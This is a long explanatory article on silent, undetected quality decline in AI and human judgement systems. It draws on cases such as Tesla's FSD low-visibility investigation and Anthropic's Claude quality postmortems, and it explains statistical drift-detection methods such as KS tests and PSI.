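# Silent decline in perception and judgement systems (the hollow period) and how it is detected

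## What a hollow period is and how its length is measured

The hollow period is the time from when a perception or judgement system starts to get worse, while its output still looks normal, until someone detects the decline. The system might be a driving system that decides from camera images whether the road ahead is clear, a diagnostic classifier that sorts X-rays into sick and healthy, a language model that answers questions about a contract, or a human inspector who passes or rejects welds. Any of these can get worse while still giving answers that arrive on time, have the right form and are not absurd. "Hollow period" is a working name rather than a standard term, but engineers and statisticians have older terms for parts of the same thing.

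### Three curves and three points in time

Three curves over the same stretch of time define the hollow period. The first is true quality, which is how often the system is right when measured against the facts. The second is the reading on the ordinary checks, which cover routine signs of health such as uptime, response time, valid format and plausible output. The third is the state of the alarm, off or on. An alarm can be an automatic statistical test or a phone call from a worried doctor.

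Onset is when true quality starts to fall. Detection is when the alarm sounds and someone learns of the decline. Between the two, ordinary checks continue to give normal results. The first visible harm can occur before, during or after detection.

Suppose a network of hospitals uses a classifier to look for pneumonia in 10,000 chest X-rays a day. On 1 December, its error rate jumps from 2% to 5%. On 12 December, a patient whose pneumonia the classifier missed returns much sicker, but the staff attribute this to bad luck. On 31 December, an audit finds the decline.

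| | November | 1 December: onset | 12 December: first visible harm | 31 December: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 98% right | drops to 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary checks | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Alarm | off | off | off | on |

The hollow period lasted 30 days, and harm was visible for the last 19 of them. Nobody in the hospitals could see the top row at the time. Investigators usually have to reconstruct the onset afterwards, which makes it the least certain of the three points. If the decline is gradual, they also have to choose whether to date the onset from the day quality began to slip or the day it fell below a tolerable level, which can change the length a good deal. Some declines end before anyone detects them, because the cause goes away or an unrelated update fixes the problem. These leave no record, so any collection of measured lengths covers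 only the declines that somebody found.

Car engineers divide time in much the same way under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which borrows the standard's terms for networked devices, defines a fault detection time interval, from the occurrence of a fault to its detection, and a fault reaction time interval, from detection until the system reaches a controlled state. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the two together must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the hazardous event it causes. The rule works well when a designer can work out how long a fault takes to become dangerous. No such figure exists for the pneumonia classifier, because the first harm to a patient might have come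 from one of the first X-rays on 1 December, or might never have come at all.

Another reason the date of the first harm is a poor guide to the date of onset is that errors do not always cause harm. In its guidelines on the standard, ISO (2018) notes that a hazard in a car may not lead to an accident, depending on whether people are exposed to it and whether they can act to control the outcome. If a doctor also reads every X-ray, most of the classifier's misses will hurt nobody, and the hollow period can last longer.

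### The established words

The nearest established term is silent failure, a failure that produces no error message, crash or visibly abnormal output. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) sorts software failures by whether the system detects them and whether the user does. A failure is signaled if the system detects and reports it. If the program crashes, the user will almost certainly notice. If the system detects the failure and works around it, the user notices nothing and is unaffected. In a silent failure, neither the system nor the user detects anything, and the program keeps running. The paper's example is a flight simulator that reproduces flight conditions imprecisely, which only someone who knows the simulator well could notice. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the observer, since a better-informed one may detect it.

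The same study uses a postal code lookup program to show why ordinary checks miss so many errors. The program can return a malformed code or a valid code for the wrong city, and a format check catches only the malformed one.

Something similar happens with language models. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a preprint by two employees of the company Metriqual, describes a fault in a gateway, the software that passes requests between applications and model providers. Two processes serving one conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the other's turn. The model kept answering from an incomplete record, and its answers got worse. Every request still returned the web's standard code for success, and response times and error rates didn't change. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they happened to be running a benchmark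 of how consistent a model stays over a long conversation. They conclude that the most severe failures in this kind of software are silent, but the evidence is thin because their catalogue has five entries and only two describe silent failures. They also left the category for changes in the model's own behaviour empty because they lacked well-documented cases.

"Silent" has a different meaning in the older literature on dependable computing, where a fail-silent system gives either correct output or none. That is nearly the opposite of a system in a hollow period. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "silent failure" for cases in which the system delivers no service at all. Software engineers now use the phrase for something closer to what the paper calls an unsignaled failure, in which the service is wrong and the system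 gives no warning.

In their scheme, a fault, such as a bug or a worn part, may cause an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error is latent until something detects it. A failure occurs only when the error reaches the delivered service. An outage is the whole period of incorrect service, until correct service is restored. If degraded answers count as incorrect service, the hollow period is the early part of an outage, before anyone knows about it.

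A hollow period differs slightly from a latent fault because the system's output has already got worse. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary for the car industry, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault (one that does damage only in combination with another) that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set interval. For example, a backup brake circuit that has failed unnoticed is a latent fault, and the car still brakes normally.

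Usage varies. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) applies "latent" to a steering sensor that drifts. The electronics can always detect a sensor that stops altogether, but a drifting sensor seems to work while delivering wrong values. To detect the drift, designers need several sensors and a vote among them. Once two sensors have drifted, they outvote the good one.

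IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, contributes the phrase "dangerous undetected failure". It refers to a failure that can stop a safety function from working and that the diagnostic tests do not pick up. Statisticians, for their part, speak of detection delay, the time or the number of cases between onset and alarm. It equals the hollow period if someone heeds the alarm at once. An alarm that was already sounding before the onset does not count as detection, and monitors do produce such alarms: Avižienis and colleagues list the false alarm next to the missed failure as the two ways in which a detecting mechanism can itself fail. (A monitor is any procedure, model or person whose task is to notice that the system has declined.)

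None of these terms should be used for a single unnoticed mistake. In November the pneumonia classifier was working properly and still misread 200 X-rays a day, most of them unnoticed. A hollow period requires a sustained change in the error rate. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish a single service failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A crash is not a hollow period either, because ordinary checks detect it within moments.

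### Labels and shifts in the data

A system's performance can decline even when all its parts work. The car industry has separate standards for this kind of decline and for faulty parts. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns worn hardware, such as a light detector that has lost sensitivity, mainly to ISO 26262. It assigns dirt on a radar cover and airborne particles that scatter the signal to ISO 21448, which covers performance limits exposed by outside conditions. Some cases involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense behind it.

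For systems that learn from data, the main cause of decline without breakage is distribution shift, a difference between the data the system was built on and the data it now receives. A system's true quality is the rate at which its outputs agree with labels, which are the true answers for each case. A label can come from an expert, a later outcome or a reference measurement. For a chest X-ray, these might be a panel of radiologists, the course of the illness or a CT scan. Labels cost money and often arrive weeks late, and a hospital without recent labels cannot plot the curve of true quality directly.

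An image x and its label y follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors as either P(x) · P(y given x) or P(y) · P(x given y). Three kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but P(y given x) does not. Suppose the hospitals buy new X-ray machines that produce images with stronger contrast. A radiologist would give any particular image the same answer as before, but the classifier may do worse because it now receives kinds of image that were rare in its training data.

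In label shift, the class frequencies change. An outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia, P(y), while the disease looks the same on an X-ray. This alone can account for the December decline, without any change in the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses one in five pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other patients. If 5% of the 10,000 daily X-rays are from patients with pneumonia, it misses 100 cases and wrongly flags 95 patients, which makes 195 errors, or about 2%. If the share rises to 21%, it misses 420 cases and wrongly flags 79 patients, which makes 499 errors, or about 5%.

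In concept shift, the relationship between the input and the correct answer changes. For example, medical authorities might revise their definition of pneumonia to include faint patches that used to count as harmless. The machines, patients, images and classifier outputs would stay the same, but some of the correct answers would change. No statistic computed from the images and outputs alone would move, whereas in the outbreak the daily number of positive results would rise from 495 to 1,759.

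Real events tend to mix the three. A shift is harmful if it lowers true quality, and not every shift does. If pneumonia falls to 1% of patients in the summer, the same classifier becomes more accurate, making only 119 errors a day, or 1.2%.

### What a delay costs

The length of a hollow period matters because errors accumulate during it. The number of extra errors each day is the new error rate minus the old one, multiplied by the number of decisions made that day. The total is the sum over all the days in the period.

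In the December example, the classifier's error rate jumped from 2% to 5%. At 10,000 decisions a day, that added 300 errors a day, or 9,000 over 30 days, to the 6,000 it would have made anyway. If the rate had instead risen steadily from 2% on the first day to 5% on the thirtieth, there would have been about 4,500 extra errors.

The shape of the decline also affects how many errors an earlier alarm prevents. With the sudden jump, each day of delay adds 300 errors, so detection on day 10 instead of day 30 would have avoided 6,000 of the 9,000. With the steady climb, the total grows with the square of the delay. Detection on day 10 would have limited the total to about 500 errors, while a climb that continued at the same pace until day 60 would produce 18,000. Early detection therefore seems useful for gradual declines, but it is also difficult, because the error rate on day 10 would be only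 3%, and so small a rise is harder to tell from chance.

When comparing hollow periods in different systems, it is often more useful to count cases than days. An inspector who judges 100 welds a day and whose error rate rises from 2% to 5% makes 90 extra errors in a month, a hundredth of the classifier's total over the same time. Measured in cases, the hollow period is 3,000 for the inspector and 300,000 for the classifier.

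The sum leaves out errors made after detection, which continue until someone repairs or withdraws the system. A five-day delay in January would add another 1,500. The sum also gives all errors equal weight. In the outbreak, missed pneumonias rise by 320 a day while false positives fall by 16, and a hospital is unlikely to regard the two as equal.

### Four views on what can reveal a decline

There are four main views on how to detect a decline sooner after it begins. The first is to monitor the system's inputs and outputs, on the assumption that a decline will disturb their usual statistical pattern. The second is to have the model estimate its own accuracy, mainly from its confidence in its answers. The third is to have an independent observer, such as a second model, a different sensor or a person, judge the same cases, and to treat disagreement as a sign that one of the two is wrong. The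 fourth is to test the system at regular intervals on cases whose correct labels are already known.

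## Documented cases in cars, language models and AI agents

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), plans and follows a path through traffic while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras, and sun glare, fog or airborne dust can degrade the images so badly that FSD fails to detect a vehicle ahead. The cars therefore also run a degradation detection system, which should recognise poor images and warn the driver. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the degradation detection system works.

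The investigation started from four crashes. By 18 March 2026, when the regulator ended the preliminary phase, it covered nine, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this phase, reports that FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle in its path or had never detected it.

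The output looked normal because FSD kept driving. A car that has failed to detect the vehicle in front can hold its lane and speed as it would on an empty road, which gives the driver no reason to intervene. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in.

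Within a single drive, the hollow period runs from when the image becomes too poor until the alert, and it probably lasts seconds. NHTSA did not give a figure in March, but in July it asked Tesla for the numbers needed to calculate one. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. These are close to the detection and reaction intervals of ISO 26262, except that the cause is fog rather than a broken part. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. In those conditions, the hollow period lasts until the driver notices or the car hits something.

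The weakness in the monitor may have lasted much longer. Tesla began dropping radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. If the system missed glare and fog from the start, more than three years passed before the regulator opened its investigation. The regulator's documents don't establish that this whole time was a hollow period, because they contain no measurement showing that detection was ever better.

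Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator, NHTSA. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the update would probably not have changed the other six.

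The count of nine crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but it would still need to know how many of those miles were driven in glare, fog or dust.

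Tesla's side of the argument comes mostly from the regulator's account and from earlier public statements. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who argued in 2021 that vision had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people drive with eyes too. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The regulator has asked for the tests behind that claim. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document with the title "Radar Saves Us". (Glare and fog affect radar much less than they affect cameras.)

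In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. According to Jalopnik, the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary phase. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by the website Electrek, gives 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's reply. It adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is right, some drivers may have received an alert that was easier to miss. In its July letter the regulator still wrote of an "alleged defect" and had not concluded that there was one.

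### Two periods of lower quality at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published accounts of two periods, one in 2025 and one in 2026, when Claude gave worse answers but the company's own tests failed to show it. Each account describes three faults. In 2025 all three overlapped, but in 2026 the third began only after Anthropic had fixed the first two.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Share of traffic |
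|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | not published |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | not published |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | not published |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | not published |
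| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | not published |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the longest of the 2025 faults to a routing error. Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts, and these servers gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, made the error far more common. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. After one misrouted request, a user's next message was likely to go to the same type of server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18%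 of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one from the likely candidates. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those candidates quickly, but for some models and batch sizes it returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be left out of the draw. A workaround added in December 2024 for a different symptom had accidentally hidden this problem. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

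The corrupted output was easier for readers to notice than the other two problems. A configuration error occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process only afterwards.

Average scores did not move partly because few requests were misrouted. Even if every misrouted request in early August had produced a useless answer, the share of good answers from Sonnet 4 would have fallen by no more than 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic adds that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still answer a test question correctly. The company also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production servers, where the routing error was. Privacy rules limited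 engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The hollow period of the routing error lasted a few days at most if it ended with the first complaints, or about three weeks if it ended with the investigation. The later date seems better, because complaints that nobody could distinguish from normal feedback did not reveal a decline, and Anthropic has not shown that the earliest ones came from people whose requests were misrouted. Even when complaints surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

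Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company disclosed the details in stages. On 9 September it confirmed two faults and said that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added that one of the faults had also affected Claude Opus 3, and said it had found the root causes of the reported problems. The postmortem on 17 September gave the figure of 16%. The log and the postmortem differ slightly on the compiler bug's dates, even though the company had its own deployment records. The log gives 26 August to 5 September, while the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the start and 4 September for the first fix.

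In 2026 the faults were in the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the faults affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call Claude. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also noted that the models were not at fault and that the many complaints were based on real problems.

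The bug that discarded reasoning resembles the gateway fault that Pandey and Singh found, in which a model kept answering from an incomplete record of the conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so the model can use it in later steps. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn of the session. Claude went on editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier changes, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly.

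Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. However, the bug affected one routine quantity, the servers' reuse of stored work from earlier turns, which failed because the history kept changing. Anthropic believes that this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which users reported as a separate problem.

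The limit on answer length was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It restricted Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran before release showed a loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. A suitable test could have detected the decline before it affected any users.

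The lower default effort fits the definition of a hollow period less well. Anthropic reduced how long Claude reasons by default to shorten waiting times, told users about the change in the product, and knew from its own evaluations that the answers would be slightly worse. It misjudged how much users would mind, and restored the higher setting after 34 days.

User complaints played the same role as in the previous year. Anthropic began looking into them in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the product. It says that users' feedback and reproducible examples ultimately made the repairs possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports, however, that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some customers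 cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent.

Estimates of how much quality fell vary widely. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, while Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one evaluation. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, and may not cover the same faults. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by the new Opus 4.7 and 51% of those done by the older Opus 4.1. This comparison between models shows little about a decline over those weeks.

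Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check the dates or the causes. Some users suspected that the company was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. Complaints continued after the last repair, and one user called Claude Code barely usable in the days around the announcement. Complaints alone are not enough to tell whether some fault remained or people had become quicker to blame the tool for ordinary mistakes.

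### Driving models that explain themselves in fog

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation with each plan, which might show when the model's perception has degraded. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to produce a 64-point path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining the choice of path.

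The two researchers, both at the chip maker NVIDIA, took 1,996 recorded driving scenes and ran the model on each one, first with clean images and then with eight altered versions. They added random noise at four strengths, made the images darker or brighter, and simulated light and dense fog. They reset the random seed before each run, so that any change in the output came from the image and not from chance. To measure true quality, they used the average distance between the planned points and the path that the car had really taken:

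error = (1/64) · Σ ‖planned point − actual point‖

The error was 2.00 m with clean images, compared with 6.32 m for a simple forecast that the car would keep going straight at the same speed. The table gives the results for some of the alterations. Its last two columns are about a monitor that raises an alarm when the explanation changes.

| Image | Average error | Explanation changed | Large path changes caught | False alarms |
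|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The model's explanations stayed fluent when the images were corrupted. In one case, the explanation for the original image was that the car was keeping its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With noise in the image, the explanation was that the car would stay in its lane because nothing critical needed attention. A passenger who read only the second explanation would have no reason for concern. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the explanations were essentially as confident for corrupted images as for clean ones, although they give no numerical measure of confidence.

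When the explanation changed, the path usually changed too. The researchers measured this with the distance between the path planned from the clean image and the path planned from the altered one. That distance averaged 21.8 m when the wording of the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. These figures sound more alarming than they are, because the formula combines all 64 points:

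distance = √( Σ ‖clean point − altered point‖² )

Dividing by 8 (√64) gives a typical gap of about 2.7 m per point in one group and 0.5 m in the other. Likewise, the 5 m threshold above which the researchers count a change of path as unsafe corresponds to about 0.6 m per point, so their remark that such a deviation is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed seems too strong. A changed path is also not necessarily worse. Under the strongest noise, 70.6% of paths moved by more than the threshold, but the average error against the real route rose by only 0.30 m.

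The monitor raises an alarm if the explanation differs by even one word from the one for the clean image. Across all eight alterations, it caught 64.7% of the large path changes and gave a false alarm in 10.2% of the other cases. Under the strongest noise, it missed more than a third of the large changes. The researchers suspect that when an image is badly degraded, the language part of the model defaults to common phrases, so the explanation stays the same while the path goes wrong.

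This monitor cannot work on the road because it needs a clean version of the same scene for comparison. The researchers had one because they added artificial fog to the original image. A car in real fog has only the foggy image and its explanation, so the monitor cannot tell whether the explanation would have been different on a clear day. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small classifier to predict bad paths from the explanation alone, but they have tested neither. Comparing successive explanations might miss fog that thickens slowly, since each would differ little from the one before.

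The results cover one model. The researchers also altered each image independently, whereas real fog and glare persist and change over time. Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on the hardware they used, longer than the 6.4 seconds its plan covers.

### Models trained on generated text

A decline can also begin in training. Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models have written. If they repeat this over several generations, the models can deteriorate, which is known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that rare content disappears first.

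A model trained on another model's output can lose facts before it loses fluency. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 of a model's output states a certain obscure fact, and that the next model learns from 10,000 sentences drawn at random from that output. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, and if none does, the next model can't learn it from them. Almost every sentence follows the rules of grammar, so a random sample is unlikely to leave them out. After a few generations, the model may still write well about a subject even though it has lost many of the details.

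Keisha, Wu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and describe a three-stage decline in which factual accuracy falls while the writing remains fluent. They call this knowledge collapse in their 2025 study of the same name. How soon it happened depended on the form of the instructions given to the model. A developer who judged each generation of the model by how natural its text sounded would not notice the loss until late.

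The evidence comes from controlled experiments, which make the problem worse than it has to be in practice. The calculation above assumes that the next model learns only from generated text. If the original sentence stays in the training data, the fact cannot vanish in this way.

### Two collections of incidents

Individual cases do not show how common silent declines are or who usually finds them. Two researchers have collected incidents to try to answer these questions, but both samples have serious limits.

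*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant that Wu runs himself, in which about 40 scheduled jobs use several language models to collect notes, write digests and send messages to one user. The study covers all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went through a phase in which all automated indicators stayed normal, and ended with a full written analysis of the cause. This phase lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

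People reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of these failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that an expected message had not come. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its configuration and behaviour, and most of them kept passing during most incidents. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if they happened again.

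In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging fault put the error messages where a language model should have received material from the user's notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu counts four incidents of fabrication. In three, a language model turned stray or unlabelled material into a plausible account, and in the other, an ordinary program presented leftover headings as a finished review.

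Wu labels the 70% figure a qualitative share, and for some other ways of discovery he gives only words such as "high" and "rising". The share for unit tests is near zero because of how he chose the sample, since a failure caught by a test would never have become a silent incident. He and the AI model Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and he acknowledges that he may be an unusually attentive user. Many of the 22 incidents are not declines in judgement. The one that stayed silent for 60 days, for instance, involved backups to an external disk. The study does show that a person who reads the output can find failures that thousands of automated checks miss, but the proportion found this way may be quite different elsewhere.

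In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) assembled 50 incidents. Of these, 36 are public incidents from many organisations, drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports. The other 14 are synthetic composites, which she leaves out of her main count. She classes 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

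The share of failures that were silent depends heavily on the kind of failure. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent. All five evaluation failures were, but this is true by definition, because that category consists of cases in which the measuring system itself had failed. Without those five, the silent share drops to 14 of 31, or 45%.

Even the adjusted figure is open to doubt. Bajaj labelled the incidents herself. A second person labelled the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed with her every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Under her full definition, a silent failure comes to light weeks to months later. If more than half of the incidents met that definition, the median time to detection would be weeks, but Bajaj gives a median of 72 hours. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software rather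 than AI, and a lawyer's filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Nobody caught the error in the filing in time, but it does not show that the model had got worse.

Bajaj notes that public records over-represent incidents that did serious harm. Declines that an engineer catches quickly seldom reach a court or a newspaper, which would make the silent share look higher than it is. Both collections also leave out declines that nobody has noticed, and this would have the opposite effect.

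## First view: watch the data going in and coming out

In many documented cases, a person noticed the decline weeks after it began. Supporters of the first view think software could alert people sooner by watching the data a system receives and the answers it gives.

Developers build and test a classifier on one collection of data, and their test results apply only to similar data. If a hospital's X-rays start to look different, nobody has checked how well the classifier works on the new ones. The change is therefore worth detecting even before anyone can tell whether it does harm.

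Inputs and outputs are also available for every case as soon as the system responds, while labels arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, because a lender has to see whether the borrower repays. A monitor can use inputs and outputs without access to the model's internals.

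Watching outputs as well as inputs can reveal faults in the system itself. When Anthropic's servers put Thai words into English answers, the users' requests were normal, but a count of unexpected characters in the answers would have risen. A hospital could likewise notice the jump in positive results on the first day of the pneumonia outbreak.

### How a two-sample test works

The usual method has four steps:

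1. Keep a reference sample of cases from a time when the system worked well.
2. Reduce each case to a few numbers. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, far too many to compare one by one. The classifier's own scores are a convenient summary.
3. Compare a recent window of cases with the reference sample, using a two-sample test. This gives the probability (the p-value) of a difference at least as large if both samples came from the same source.
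4. Correct for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the hospitals have bought new X-ray machines and want to know whether the classifier's pneumonia scores have changed. They take 200 X-rays from November and 200 from this week.

| Pneumonia score | November | This week | November, running total | This week, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
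| below 0.2 | 120 | 90 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 44 | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 18 | 26 | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 12 | 20 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.8 and above | 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two running totals:

D = max | share of November scores below s − share of this week's scores below s |

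The full test checks every score s, not just the five bands. If it finds no larger gap, D is 0.15 and the p-value is about 0.022. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the hospitals would raise an alarm.

But suppose they also test four other numbers for each X-ray, such as its brightness and contrast. Five independent tests at 0.05 each would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here, so a p-value of 0.022 no longer triggers an alarm. If the hospitals compare two sets of 500 X-rays and find the same proportions, the p-value drops to about 0.00003, which does trigger one. At 10,000 X-rays a day, they can collect 500 in just over an hour.

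The Bonferroni correction in this example covers only the five tests done at one time. If the hospitals repeat the procedure every day with fresh samples, they should still expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

Banks and lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which adds up the changes across the bands:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) · ln(recent share / reference share)

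For the table above, the PSI is 0.11. A common rule of thumb treats anything over 0.2 as a significant shift, so a lender using that rule would do nothing, even with 500 cases in each sample. Unlike the p-value, the PSI measures how large a change is rather than how hard it would be to explain by chance. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a companion paper to Solozobov's, such rules of thumb have no known error rates. Neither the PSI nor the KS test shows whether the classifier has become less accurate.

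### How many cases a test needs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). They altered the collections by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, removing images of one class, and making adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool a classifier. Most of these alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the images.

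The researchers tried several ways to reduce each image to a few numbers. The best method used the probabilities that the classifier gave to each class, with a separate KS test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. Its average detection rate across all the shifts was 47% with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. The researchers were surprised that running many separate tests worked about as well as one joint test on all the numbers, despite the heavy correction. They also trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, but it needed more data and detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images.

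The averages hide large differences between shifts. The table gives the detection rates for the best method.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial images | 43% | 83% | 90% |
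| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

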